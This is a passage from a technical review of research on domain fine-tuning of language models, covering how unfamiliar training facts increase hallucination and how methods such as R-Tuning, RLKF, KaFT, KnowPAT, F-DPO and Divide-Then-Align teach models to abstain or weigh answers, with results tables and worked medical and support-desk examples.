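K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. When half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns both halves. None of the test facts appeared in the training set, so the model was getting worse at recalling what it already knew. In the most extreme run, the researchers trained only on unknown facts, and accuracy on highly known questions was 95.6% when they stopped early and 55.8% when they trained until the model had memorized the set.

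Training on "maybe known" facts gave the best results of any single category, with 43.6% accuracy on the full test compared with 40.5% for "highly known" facts. Training on facts that a model recalls unreliably seems to make it better at retrieving other such facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the test questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, while the model trained on the real answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Conditional accuracy no longer fell with further training. This is a large improvement, but 61.8% conditional accuracy is above the answer threshold only if the error penalty λ is below about 1.6, so even a support desk with λ = 4 could not use this model.

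In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why the relabeling works. When a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning which responses are common among them. They call such a response a "blind guess" and predict that the model will give one whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

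They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to choosing B half the time and C half the time. In a trivia experiment, they trained three versions of the model:

- The version trained on real answers throughout gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
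- The version trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more and more.
- The version trained on the same number of "I don't know" responses, attached to random questions, abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Abstention examples therefore have to be paired with questions the model can't answer, which is why the boundary labels matter. A team that adds a few hundred refusals to its training data without checking what the model knows is repeating the third version.

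Rewards had the same effect in reinforcement learning. With +2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention (an effective penalty of λ = 0), the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0 instead (λ = 1.5), it abstained. Reward models also made blind guesses when scoring unfamiliar material. When Kang and colleagues used reward models to train a model to write biographies and the plots of books and films, scores that were too high did more damage than scores that were too low.

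Both studies used models that are now old. Gekhman and colleagues tested only short answers, and used a single model because sorting the questions took more than 15 million runs. Their advice has still influenced practice. They report that Meta's developers chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests another way the damage spreads in its review of this research. It cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. An assistant that has just learned that code E41 means a blocked drain might start to blame drains for other faults. This error comes from the content of the new fact, so it could occur even in a model trained on plenty of examples of abstention.

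### Giving unfamiliar examples less weight

The simplest remedy is to delete training questions the model can't answer, but this also deletes the knowledge the team wanted to add. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, keep these questions and reduce their influence. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers each multiple-choice training question 100 times, 10 times for each of 10 orderings of the options.
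2. The share of answers that match the reference is the question's *conflict score*. The name is confusing, because a high score means little conflict between the model's knowledge and the training answer.
3. The researchers sort the questions by score and divide them into four equal groups, called wrong, might-wrong, might-right and right.
4. During SFT they multiply the loss on each question by 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 1, depending on its group.

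The groups are relative, so a quarter of the questions will be labeled "wrong" even for a model that knows most of the material. A team could instead use fixed cut-offs, as with boundary labels.

Sampling and reordering affected which questions ended up in the "wrong" group. Llama 3 8B averaged 54.4% across six medical tests after training on a random quarter of MedQA, and 27.2% after training on the "wrong" quarter. When the researchers chose that quarter from the single most probable answer to each question, the score fell only to 49.0%, which suggests that this simpler check included many questions the model could answer.

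They also divided the MedQA test questions into four groups by conflict score. The table shows the accuracy of two of the trained models on each group:

| Training questions | Wrong | Might-wrong | Might-right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" quarter | 28.9% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 25.1% |
| "Right" quarter | 7.6% | 47.2% | 88.4% | 98.8% |

The model trained on the "wrong" quarter probably learned very little medicine and stopped using what it knew. It scored close to 25% on every group of test questions, which is what a model would get by picking at random among the four options. Zhong and colleagues point out that this training gave better results on the "wrong" test questions, but random choices beat 7.6% there only because that group consists of questions on which the original model reliably picks a wrong option. The result looks like the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described.

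The weighting itself had a much smaller effect. These are average accuracies on the six medical tests, three in English and three in Chinese:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | "Wrong" quarter removed | KaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.3% | 46.6% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 63.9% | 64.2% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.2% | 54.6% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 45.3% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 48.3% |

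KaFT beat ordinary SFT by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points and deletion by 0.6 to 1.3. When the researchers replaced the reference answers in the "wrong" quarter with the model's own wrong answers, three of the four models did better than they had after training on the correct answers. The comparison shows how much training on a correct answer can harm a model that has no basis for it, though nobody should train a clinical assistant on wrong answers.

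The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B separately on questions in history, engineering and law, and tested each model on its own subject. KaFT scored 66.4% in history, 67.2% in engineering and 61.2% in law, compared with 64.4%, 65.2% and 60.8% for ordinary SFT. All these scores are multiples of 0.4%, so each test probably has 250 questions. KaFT's advantage would then be five questions in history, five in engineering and one in law, which is weak evidence that the method works in other fields.

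Zhong and colleagues also report that KaFT reduces hallucination. On the HaluEval benchmark, Llama 3 8B scored 55.4% after ordinary SFT and 57.4% after KaFT. But in HaluEval the model judges whether a given text contains invented content, so the score doesn't measure how often the model invents things in its own answers. None of the medical tests allowed the model to abstain, and the experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters. *KnowTuning* (2024), a related method for written answers, improved completeness, factuality and logic on general and medical questions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

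### KnowPAT: preferring answers that use the right facts

KaFT changes how much a model learns from each correct answer. A preference method also shows the model worse answers to avoid. One such method is KnowPAT, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Knowledgeable Preference Alignment for LLMs in Domain-specific Question Answering* as the first to apply preference alignment to specialist question answering with a domain knowledge base. The results below come from the paper's June 2024 revision.

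The researchers, some of them at Huawei, wanted an assistant for cloud-computing products. Their system searches a knowledge base for the facts most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. Some of these facts may be irrelevant, so the model has to learn which to ignore. For example, a customer who asks how to reset a product's MAC means its media access control, but the knowledge base may also contain the fact that MAC is a brand of lipstick.

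For each training question, KnowPAT builds two sets of four answers, ranked from best to worst:

| Rank | Style set | Knowledge set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer written by a human expert | The same expert answer |
| 2 | ChatGPT's answer | Model's answer with the most similar facts |
| 3 | ChatGLM-6B's answer | Model's answer with no facts |
| 4 | Vicuna-7B's answer | Model's answer with less similar facts |

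If the system normally retrieves k facts, the less similar ones are those ranked k + 1 to 2k. They are close enough to the question to look relevant but usually don't help. Zhang and colleagues found that these facts often misled the model, so they ranked an answer given without facts above one given with misleading facts. The ranking follows a fixed rule, so an answer given with misleading facts comes last even if the model ignores them and answers correctly from memory.

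Training combines ordinary SFT on the expert answer with an alignment loss. For each set of four answers:

A = Σᵢ wᵢ × [ log(1 + e^(−Sᵢ)) + Σⱼ log(1 + e^(Sⱼ)) ]

L = L_SFT + (c/3) × A

Sᵢ is the average log-probability per token the model gives answer i. The outer sum runs over the top three answers, and the inner sum over all answers ranked below answer i. The first term in the bracket falls when answer i becomes more probable, and the others fall when the lower-ranked answers become less probable. For example, if training lowers S for the misled answer from −0.6 to −2, its term falls from 0.44 to 0.13. The developer chooses c, which sets the strength of the alignment loss. Unlike the DPO loss, this one needs no reference model.

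The weight wᵢ is (Sᵢ − S_min) / (S_max − S_min), where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest scores in the set. The weight is 0 for the answer that is least probable under the model. If that is the expert's answer, the alignment loss gives no weight to preferring it, and only the SFT loss raises its probability.

The researchers trained Atom-7B, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, on 8,909 cloud-product questions and, separately, on a public set of 2,132 urology questions. Their main metric, BLEU-4, measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

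| Training | Cloud products | Urology |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.05 | 8.31 |
| DPO | 7.81 | 8.99 |
| Best competing method | 8.41 | 9.37 |
| KnowPAT | 11.14 | 11.38 |

KnowPAT scored highest on all eight text-similarity metrics for cloud products and on seven of the eight for urology. Both preference sets contributed. On cloud products, BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, fell from 22.56 for the full method to 17.57 without the style set and 16.12 without the knowledge set. However, the paper's main table gives KnowPAT a BLEU-1 of 21.87, which the ablation table lists as the score without the weights wᵢ, so the main results may come from that simpler version.

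In blind comparisons on 100 questions, human judges usually rated KnowPAT's answers as good as or better than those of competing methods. This is useful evidence about quality, but neither the human ratings nor the similarity metrics measured how often an answer was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a question about handling a disk-performance error, the expert recommended replacing the disk with one that meets the specification, while KnowPAT recommended replacing the server. Zhang and colleagues present KnowPAT's answer as correct, and in their English translation it shares most of its words with the expert's, but an engineer who followed it would replace the wrong equipment.

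Neither of KnowPAT's preference sets contains an abstention, and its experiments did not measure abstention. "I don't know" would share almost no words with any reference answer, so its BLEU score would be near zero even when it was the right response. KnowPAT is good evidence that preference training can improve a model's use of domain facts, but not that it reduces confident errors. Showing that would require preference pairs that contain abstentions and a test that counts them.

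### Wnuan: reinforcement learning on the remaining errors

Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Wnuan*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, to answer questions about a company's internal policies, technical standards and procedures from memory. They worked in three stages:

1. An automated pipeline turned the company's documents into 221,294 training questions with answers. The model rewrote the answers in its own wording where the meaning stayed close to the original. The researchers found no separate gain in accuracy from this rewriting.
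2. SFT on these questions, mixed with 106,950 general examples to limit the loss of other abilities, produced a first specialist model.
3. The researchers tested this model on 230,183 questions from the same documents and found 56,147 that it still answered incorrectly. They then used GRPO on those questions, sampling five answers to each.

They tested the model on 707 separate questions curated by company staff. An answer counts as acceptable if it is correct or partly correct:

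| | Original model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 52.8% | 80.1% | 91.5% |
| Answers with hallucinations | 65.9% | 33.7% | 15.7% |
| Average on three general tests | 88.6% | 84.6% | 83.4% |

The reported hallucination rates are probably too low, because the automatic judges found only 66% of the hallucinations that an expert identified in a sample of the SFT model's answers. The judges' acceptability ratings matched the expert's 90.5% of the time.

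In a controlled comparison with equal numbers of training steps, concentrating on the remaining errors led to 89.4% acceptable answers, while a random selection of the same size led to 86.4%. The last stage made 101 unacceptable answers acceptable, but it also made 20 acceptable ones unacceptable and lowered the score on a test of following instructions by 6.5 points.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 2024 experiments, even though the researchers trained heavily on questions the model got wrong. Wnuan's test covers the same company knowledge as its training data, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tested facts that the training left out. Wnuan also had many questions from each document, so the model was trained on related facts repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so a correct answer that it produces once in five attempts can become more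 common. In SFT, by contrast, the target may be an answer the model would never have produced.

The reward doesn't discourage guessing, however. It is 60% accuracy, 30% writing quality and 10% format, with no separate credit for abstaining. If all five answers are completely wrong, their scores can differ only in writing quality and format, so GRPO reinforces the best-written one. Shi and colleagues did not test the model on questions outside the company's documents, where guessing would do the most harm.

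Teaching a model to reason with facts is also harder than teaching it the facts. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B on the manuals for JP1, a family of business software from Hitachi. They used *continued pretraining* (next-token prediction on the documents), followed by SFT on 12,305 questions made from the manuals. They tested the model on ten customer questions that the service desk had been unable to answer. The trained model did as well from memory as the original model did with the relevant facts in its prompt, so it had learned to recall them. But it succeeded in only 39% of attempts, because it often failed to draw the right conclusion from the facts or to write a complete answer.

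On a wider set of questions, a JP1 expert judged 10 of the trained model's 20 answers useful, compared with 7 for the original model. But 9 of the trained model's 10 useful answers contained misinformation. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a model that can recall a product's manual may still need to abstain on difficult questions about the product.

### When to add knowledge and when to teach abstention

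Training a model on new knowledge helps only if its answers are then reliable enough to give. At λ = 4, a model that abstains on every question about a new product scores 0. If training makes it answer all of them with 70% accuracy, it scores −0.5 per question, which is worse than before training. At 90% accuracy, it scores 0.5. If Wnuan's acceptable answers count as right and all others as wrong, the SFT model would score almost exactly 0 at λ = 4, no better than abstaining on everything, and the GRPO model would score about 0.58. For the clinic, where λ = 16.5, even the GRPO model would score below 0.

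The boundary labels can guide the choice for each group of questions:

| What the team finds | Suggested training |
|---|---|
| The model is usually right | Keep some examples, so that it continues to answer |
| The model is sometimes right | Train on the correct answers |
| The model is never right, but the facts are stable, well documented and often needed | Add the knowledge with many questions per document, then test again |
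| The model is never right, and the facts change often | Supply current documents with each question, and teach abstention for when they don't help |
| The model is never right, and there is no reliable source or few users ask | Teach abstention |

A team should train the model on domain knowledge first, then relabel its questions, and then train the model to abstain. If it trains abstention first, it will teach the model to decline questions about fault codes and then have to undo that lesson when it adds the codes.

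Two small test sets can reveal damage early. The first contains questions that the model answered reliably before training. If accuracy on these falls, that is a reason to stop sooner or give unfamiliar examples less weight. The second tests facts deliberately left out of the training data. For example, the manufacturer could train the model on 450 of its 500 fault codes and then ask about the other 50. The model has had no chance to learn these codes, so if it names a part for most of them, it has learned to guess.

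## Building preference pairs from the knowledge boundary

Once a model has learned what it can of a field and the team has relabeled its questions, the team can use the labels to build preference pairs. A pair can show the model both what to say and what to avoid saying in response to the same question. For a model that answers from memory, the recipe has two rules:

- For a question inside the boundary, prefer a correct answer to an abstention, and also to a wrong answer.
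- For a question outside it, prefer an abstention to a wrong answer that the model itself produced.

Pairs that include retrieved documents need different rules, because the right response then also depends on what the documents contain.

### Two medical questions, from samples to pairs

Suppose a team is building a study aid for medical students and sets the error penalty λ at 4, which makes the cut-off 0.8. The model answers each question ten times. The sampled answers in this example are invented, but the reference answers are real.

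| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the antidote to paracetamol (acetaminophen) overdose? | Which enzyme is deficient in Pompe disease? |
| Reference answer | Acetylcysteine | Acid alpha-glucosidase |
| Sampled answers | Acetylcysteine (9), naloxone (1) | Glucose-6-phosphatase (6), glycogen debranching enzyme (3), glucocerebrosidase (1) |
| Share correct | 0.9 | 0 |
| Boundary label | Inside | Outside |

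The two questions give four pairs:

| Question | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote | Acetylcysteine. | I don't know. |
| Antidote | Acetylcysteine. | Naloxone. |
| Pompe disease | I don't know. | Glucose-6-phosphatase. |
| Pompe disease | I don't know. | Glycogen debranching enzyme. |

If the data contained only the Pompe pairs, the model could reduce its loss by making "I don't know" more probable on every question. The first antidote pair discourages this. The Pompe question needs two pairs because direct preference optimization (DPO) compares only two responses at a time. If a single pair rejected glucose-6-phosphatase, the model could still name the debranching enzyme.

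No pair prefers acid alpha-glucosidase, because the model never gave that answer and training on unfamiliar facts can teach it to guess.

λ doesn't appear in the DPO loss and affects the pairs only through the cut-off. The clinic's answer threshold is 0.94, so nine correct answers out of ten are too few, and the antidote question would count as outside the boundary. It would give one pair, with "I don't know" preferred to the wrong answer "Naloxone". Even with this strict cut-off, no pair rejects the correct answer.

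### R-Tuning: replacing the answer

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of three influential methods, used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without preference pairs. It had a model answer each training question once and divided the questions by whether the answer was right. The main version keeps the reference answer for every question and adds "I am sure" after it if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the reference answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 expressions of ignorance.

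These are the variant's results with LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU:

| Test questions | Share answered by R-Tuning-R | Conditional accuracy | Accuracy of ordinary SFT, which answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 44.0% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30.2% | 76.1% | 41.8% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 42.5% | 57.5% | 43.0% |
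| MMLU, new subjects | 48.3% | 67.3% | 51.2% |

On the trained ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning-R answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly, while ordinary SFT answered 67% correctly and 33% incorrectly. R-Tuning-R therefore has the higher expected score only if λ is above about 1.

After training, the smaller LLaMA-7B answered just 9.6% of the MMLU questions in its trained subjects. It could answer few questions reliably even before training, when it scored 26.8% on a test where guessing gives about 25%, so the low answer rate is weak evidence of severe over-abstention.

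### Cheng and colleagues: SFT against preference training

Two months later, Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama 2 7B on the same boundary labels, which counted a trivia question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right. Their DPO version worked as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on half of the labeled questions, with one fixed refusal sentence as the target for unknown ones.
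2. They sampled new answers from this fine-tuned model on the other half.
3. For known questions, they preferred a correct sample to the refusal. For unknown ones, they preferred the refusal to a wrong sample.
4. They trained on these pairs with DPO and added a small SFT loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.01.

The first step matters because the original model rarely declined anything. The small SFT loss also matters, because without it the model sometimes failed to produce the refusal sentence properly. Adding it raised the model's main score from 66.1% to 77.9%, but it lowered the score slightly with looser labels, which required only half of the samples to be right.

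That main score is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or declined when the label was "unknown". The table gives both parts for 11,313 trivia questions, and the total for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the training didn't include:

| Method | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Total | Total on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
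| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Reward model choosing the best of ten answers | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| SFT with a confidence level in the prompt | 27.4% | 48.6% | 75.9% | 72.3% |

After SFT the model declined 43% of the questions it had originally answered correctly ten times out of ten. DPO recovered many of the lost correct answers, but the model also attempted more of the questions labelled "unknown". Those it attempted made up 16.4% of all the trivia questions, compared with 8.8% after SFT. The total counts a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad, so it can't show which model is better for a clinic.

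The method in the last row combines data sets built with different cut-offs and adds the matching confidence level to each prompt. An operator can then make the model more or less cautious by changing that level, without retraining the model. This is useful for a support desk that uses a different λ for each class of question.

### RLKF: three cases, and a substitute for reference answers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, introduced a method they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). It chooses one type of pair for each question according to how many sampled answers are correct:

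- All correct: prefer a correct answer to a refusal.
- Some correct: prefer a correct answer to a wrong one.
- None correct: prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

For questions without reference answers, the method ranks answering above refusing if more than half of the samples give the same answer, and refusing above answering if fewer than half do. It uses these pairs to further train a reward model already trained on general preference data, then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score well on that model.

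The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on arithmetic and word problems, with reference answers only for the arithmetic, and ran a separate experiment on trivia. "Before" in this table means the original model with no system prompt:

| Test | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 36.1% | 59.4% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Trivia | 58.9% | 38.8% | 50.1% | 18.1% |
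| Word problems | 24.6% | 73.8% | 17.0% | 40.4% |

The model avoided many wrong answers while losing only a few correct ones. But only about 73% of the answers it gave on arithmetic and trivia were correct, so they are worth giving only if λ is below about 2.7. On word problems, most of the answers it still gave were wrong.

Pairs based on agreement were the weak part of the method. Xu and colleagues tested how often the reward model picked the better response in word-problem pairs. Its accuracy was 51.6% after general preference training, 53.4% after adding the agreement pairs, and 67.1% after also adding the graded arithmetic pairs. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, the agreement rule ranks that answer above a refusal, so a medical team has good reason to pay for reference answers.

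Xu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training, in which the model abstains when ten sampled answers disagree too much. On word problems, it gave more correct answers (20.1%) and far fewer wrong ones (22.9%) than RLKF, but used ten times the computation per question. On arithmetic, RLKF made fewer errors (11.9% against 20.1%). The simpler method is worth testing before any training if a team can run several samples per question.

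### The share of abstention examples

To see how the balance of the data affects behavior, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share of questions whose target was an answer. As that share rose, the model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was larger on trivia and science exam questions, where the model knew more, than on two harder question sets. They conclude that this kind of training can't remove over-abstention and wrong answers at the same time. In their survey, Wen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in safety training, where a few refusal examples reduce harmful responses but too many make a model overly defensive.

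The initial share of unknown questions depends on the cut-off and how hard the questions are. In Cheng and colleagues' trivia test set, 55% of questions counted as unknown. A team can change this share without moving its cut-off by leaving out some questions of the more common kind. No single share suits every field, so a practical approach is to train two or three versions with different shares and compare their expected scores at the team's own λ on questions set aside for tuning.

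### Whose mistakes to use

Boundary labels and rejected answers should both come from the model in training. Cheng and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on Llama 2 with labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan 2:

| Source of labels | Share answered | Conditional accuracy | Needless abstentions, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 34.6% | 82.6% | 19.2% |
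| Mistral | 21.7% | 84.7% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan 2 | 10.6% | 83.8% | 36.4% |

With the borrowed labels, Llama 2 answered far fewer questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable. The drop may be partly because those data sets have more "unknown" labels, not only because the labels poorly match what Llama 2 knows.

The case for using the model's own wrong answers as the rejected answers is based on how DPO works, not on a direct comparison. DPO's loss depends on ratios of probabilities, so cutting a wrong answer's probability from 50% to 5% lowers the loss by the same amount as cutting another's from 0.01% to 0.001%, but only the first change prevents many errors. If another model wrote the rejected answers, training may go toward suppressing mistakes that this model would almost never make.

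### Borderline questions

Removing questions near the boundary helps a little. An and colleagues kept only the questions whose ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Qwen3-8B's combined score for answering and abstaining was then 1.2 points higher on trivia and 1.3 points higher on Natural Questions than after SFT on labels from a single answer per question.

Xu and colleagues' middle case offers a way to keep such questions. Its pairs prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and don't teach the model whether to abstain, so a mistaken boundary label does no harm. But the middle case includes every question with at least one correct and one wrong sample, even those the model gets right only twice in ten tries, on which it should abstain in a service with λ = 4. The study aid could limit these neutral pairs to questions with, say, six or seven correct samples out of ten, and prefer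 abstention to a wrong answer on questions with fewer.

### The wording of an abstention

Cheng and colleagues used one refusal sentence throughout, while Xu and colleagues drew on 50 when the model had none of its own. Software can easily detect a fixed sentence, which matters if an abstention sends the question to a pharmacist. But a fixed sentence doesn't help the user, whereas a response that identifies missing information, such as a patient's weight, lets the user supply it.

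*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents, includes Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to say what information is missing. The model abstained on 87.7% of the questions it should have declined and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. A model can therefore explain its abstentions and still attempt most answerable questions, but these results don't show whether the explanations improved its decisions about when to abstain.

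Explaining an abstention is more useful when the question lacks details than when the model lacks knowledge. A model that doesn't know which enzyme is deficient in Pompe disease can't say much more than that, and if training rewards longer explanations, it may invent facts to fill them. For such questions, a short abstention that names the subject and a suitable reference work is safer.

### Mixing in general data

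A model trained only on questions to answer or decline may start declining ordinary requests, such as rewriting a letter. A sensible precaution is to include pairs for such requests in which the helpful response is preferred to a refusal, but there is little evidence on how many a team needs. Wen and colleagues report that Brahman and colleagues (2024) found that models refused too much and lost general abilities when abstention training updated all their parameters. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, reduced both problems.

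### F-DPO: repairing pairs that prefer a falsehood

Many companies already have preference data, for example from ratings of past chats. Some of those pairs will prefer a fluent error to a plain correct answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a fix called F-DPO:

1. A judge, here GPT-4o-mini, labels each response as factual or hallucinated.
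2. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them.
3. Where one response is factual and the other isn't, training demands a larger gap between them.

The third step subtracts a fixed margin γ inside the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β × [ D − γ ] )

D is the bracketed term in the ordinary DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. For all other pairs, γ is 0. A pair changes the model with a strength proportional to σ(β(γ − D)). If β is 0.1 and D has reached 20, ordinary DPO has 12% of its full strength. With γ at 100, the value used in the main experiments, the pair still has almost full strength. The margin therefore keeps training the model on the difference between true and false after the effect of ordinary DPO would have weakened.

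The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs, some of them with synthetic errors. They then measured the share of responses that the judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. For Qwen3-8B, this share was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, but left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training (11.6% against 9.8%). The same judge labeled the training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's errors, although its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8).

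TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, doesn't depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the single true option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On a second measure, which allows several true options, F-DPO raised its score from 0.357 to 0.531. The reported gains of 17% and 49% are relative and come from one model on 500 questions.

F-DPO doesn't train models to abstain. When both responses are false, it keeps the original preference, so the model learns to favor one falsehood over another. Chaduvula and colleagues tried removing these pairs from the training of five models, and the share of poor responses rose for three and fell for two. They did not test pairing each false response with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. They state that their definition of hallucination doesn't explicitly cover specialist factuality, such as legal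 or medical correctness. A team in those fields would need to get its labels from an expert or a trusted reference source.

### Little evidence from specialist fields

DPO studies that train abstention on medical, legal or financial questions are hard to find. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is one, but it concerns answers from retrieved text. Small models told to refuse when the text was insufficient often refused even when it contained the answer. Without that instruction, they responded 79% of the time when given the wrong text. The researchers turned to DPO because neither prompt got the models to refuse only when they should.

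*MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a model of about 0.1 billion parameters, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers to medical questions. Training greatly widened the gap in probability between the two kinds of answer but hardly changed accuracy. The model is very small, but the result fits the view that preference pairs sharpen what a model knows without adding much knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues used medical exam questions to train abstention, but with reinforcement learning. A medical team that follows the recipe for preference pairs is therefore relying mostly on results from trivia and arithmetic.

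### How the training fails

Coverage alone can't reveal over-abstention, so the team has to rerun the declined questions on the model as it was before abstention training. In *DeclineCraft*, two models trained with preference optimization to answer only from retrieved documents abstained correctly about 90% of the time, but attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions. Answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% in one model and from 57.9% to 24.5% in the other.

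If most training questions about enzyme deficiencies have "I don't know" as the preferred response, the model may learn to decline any question containing the word "enzyme". Average scores can hide this. After RLKF, Llama 2 refused less often on addition and subtraction and more often on multiplication and division. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned which problems were difficult, but a model that reacted only to the type of operation would show the same pattern.

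A better test compares questions within one topic. The study aid should still name the enzyme deficient in phenylketonuria (phenylalanine hydroxylase) if it could do so before training, even though it declines the question about Pompe disease. The training data should also include similarly worded known and unknown questions from every topic, so that topic words don't predict the label.

**Loss of accuracy outside the training data.** R-Tuning-R with a 3-billion-parameter model answered 45% of ParaRel questions in its trained subjects and 41% in new ones, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 83% to 44%. It was much worse at choosing which questions to answer in the new subjects. Accuracy fell less in the larger models, and Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe refusal as a general skill that carries over between tasks. Wen and colleagues cite contrary results from Feng and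 colleagues (2024), in which abstention training generalized poorly across fields and models.

The opposite reaction is also possible. When Xu and colleagues used SFT on arithmetic alone, the model declined only about 10% of arithmetic questions but 80% of word problems. RLKF declined fewer word problems, but its training had included them, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training generalizes better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, DPO's total was 3.1 points above SFT's on trivia but 3.4 points below it on Natural Questions, which neither method's training had included. A team can check for both reactions by leaving one subject, such as pediatrics, out of training and comparing the model's coverage and conditional accuracy on that subject with its results on the others.

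## Systems that retrieve documents before answering

Many specialist assistants search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the model's prompt before answering, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Such a system can answer a question if the model learned the answer in training or the search finds it. Boundary labels based only on what the model learned in training will therefore mark some questions as unanswerable even though the documents contain the answers.

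### One support question, four cases

Suppose a customer asks a dishwasher maker's assistant what fault code E41 means. On the customer's machine it means a blocked drain hose, but on another machine in the range it means an open door. Four situations are possible:

| Case | The model's answers without documents | The search returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Blocked drain hose, every time | The right manual page | Blocked drain hose |
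| Model only | Blocked drain hose, every time | The other machine's page | Blocked drain hose |
| Documents only | Various wrong parts | The right manual page | Blocked drain hose |
| Neither | Various wrong parts | The other machine's page | I don't know |

When neither the model nor the documents have the answer, the page about the other machine makes "open door" look well supported. Using only the model's memory to decide when it should abstain would teach it to decline the question that only the documents can answer, and using only the passages would teach it to decline the question that only the model can answer. Which case a question falls into also depends on the search engine, so adding the right manual to the collection can move a question from "neither" to "documents only" without changing the model.

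### Divide-Then-Align

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts training questions into these four cases and builds preference pairs for each. It starts from models that other researchers had fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant passages. That earlier fine-tuning teaches a model to answer regardless of what the passages contain, and two of the three models never abstained in the tests.

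The labeling has three steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times without documents. The question counts as known only if all ten answers contain the reference answer.
2. A search engine fetches three passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o judges whether they contain or directly imply the reference answer.
3. The two results place the question in one of the four cases.

GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators on 93% of 100 sampled cases, compared with 76% for a simple text search for the answer. In one disagreement, a passage mentioned that the government had introduced Bahamian dollar notes in 1966. GPT-4o accepted this as evidence of what money to take to the Bahamas, but most of the annotators did not. A pharmacist or lawyer may well want the annotators' stricter standard.

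The pairs follow from the case:

| Case | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Reference answer | "I don't know" |
| Model only | Reference answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given with the passages |
| Documents only | Reference answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with and without the passages |
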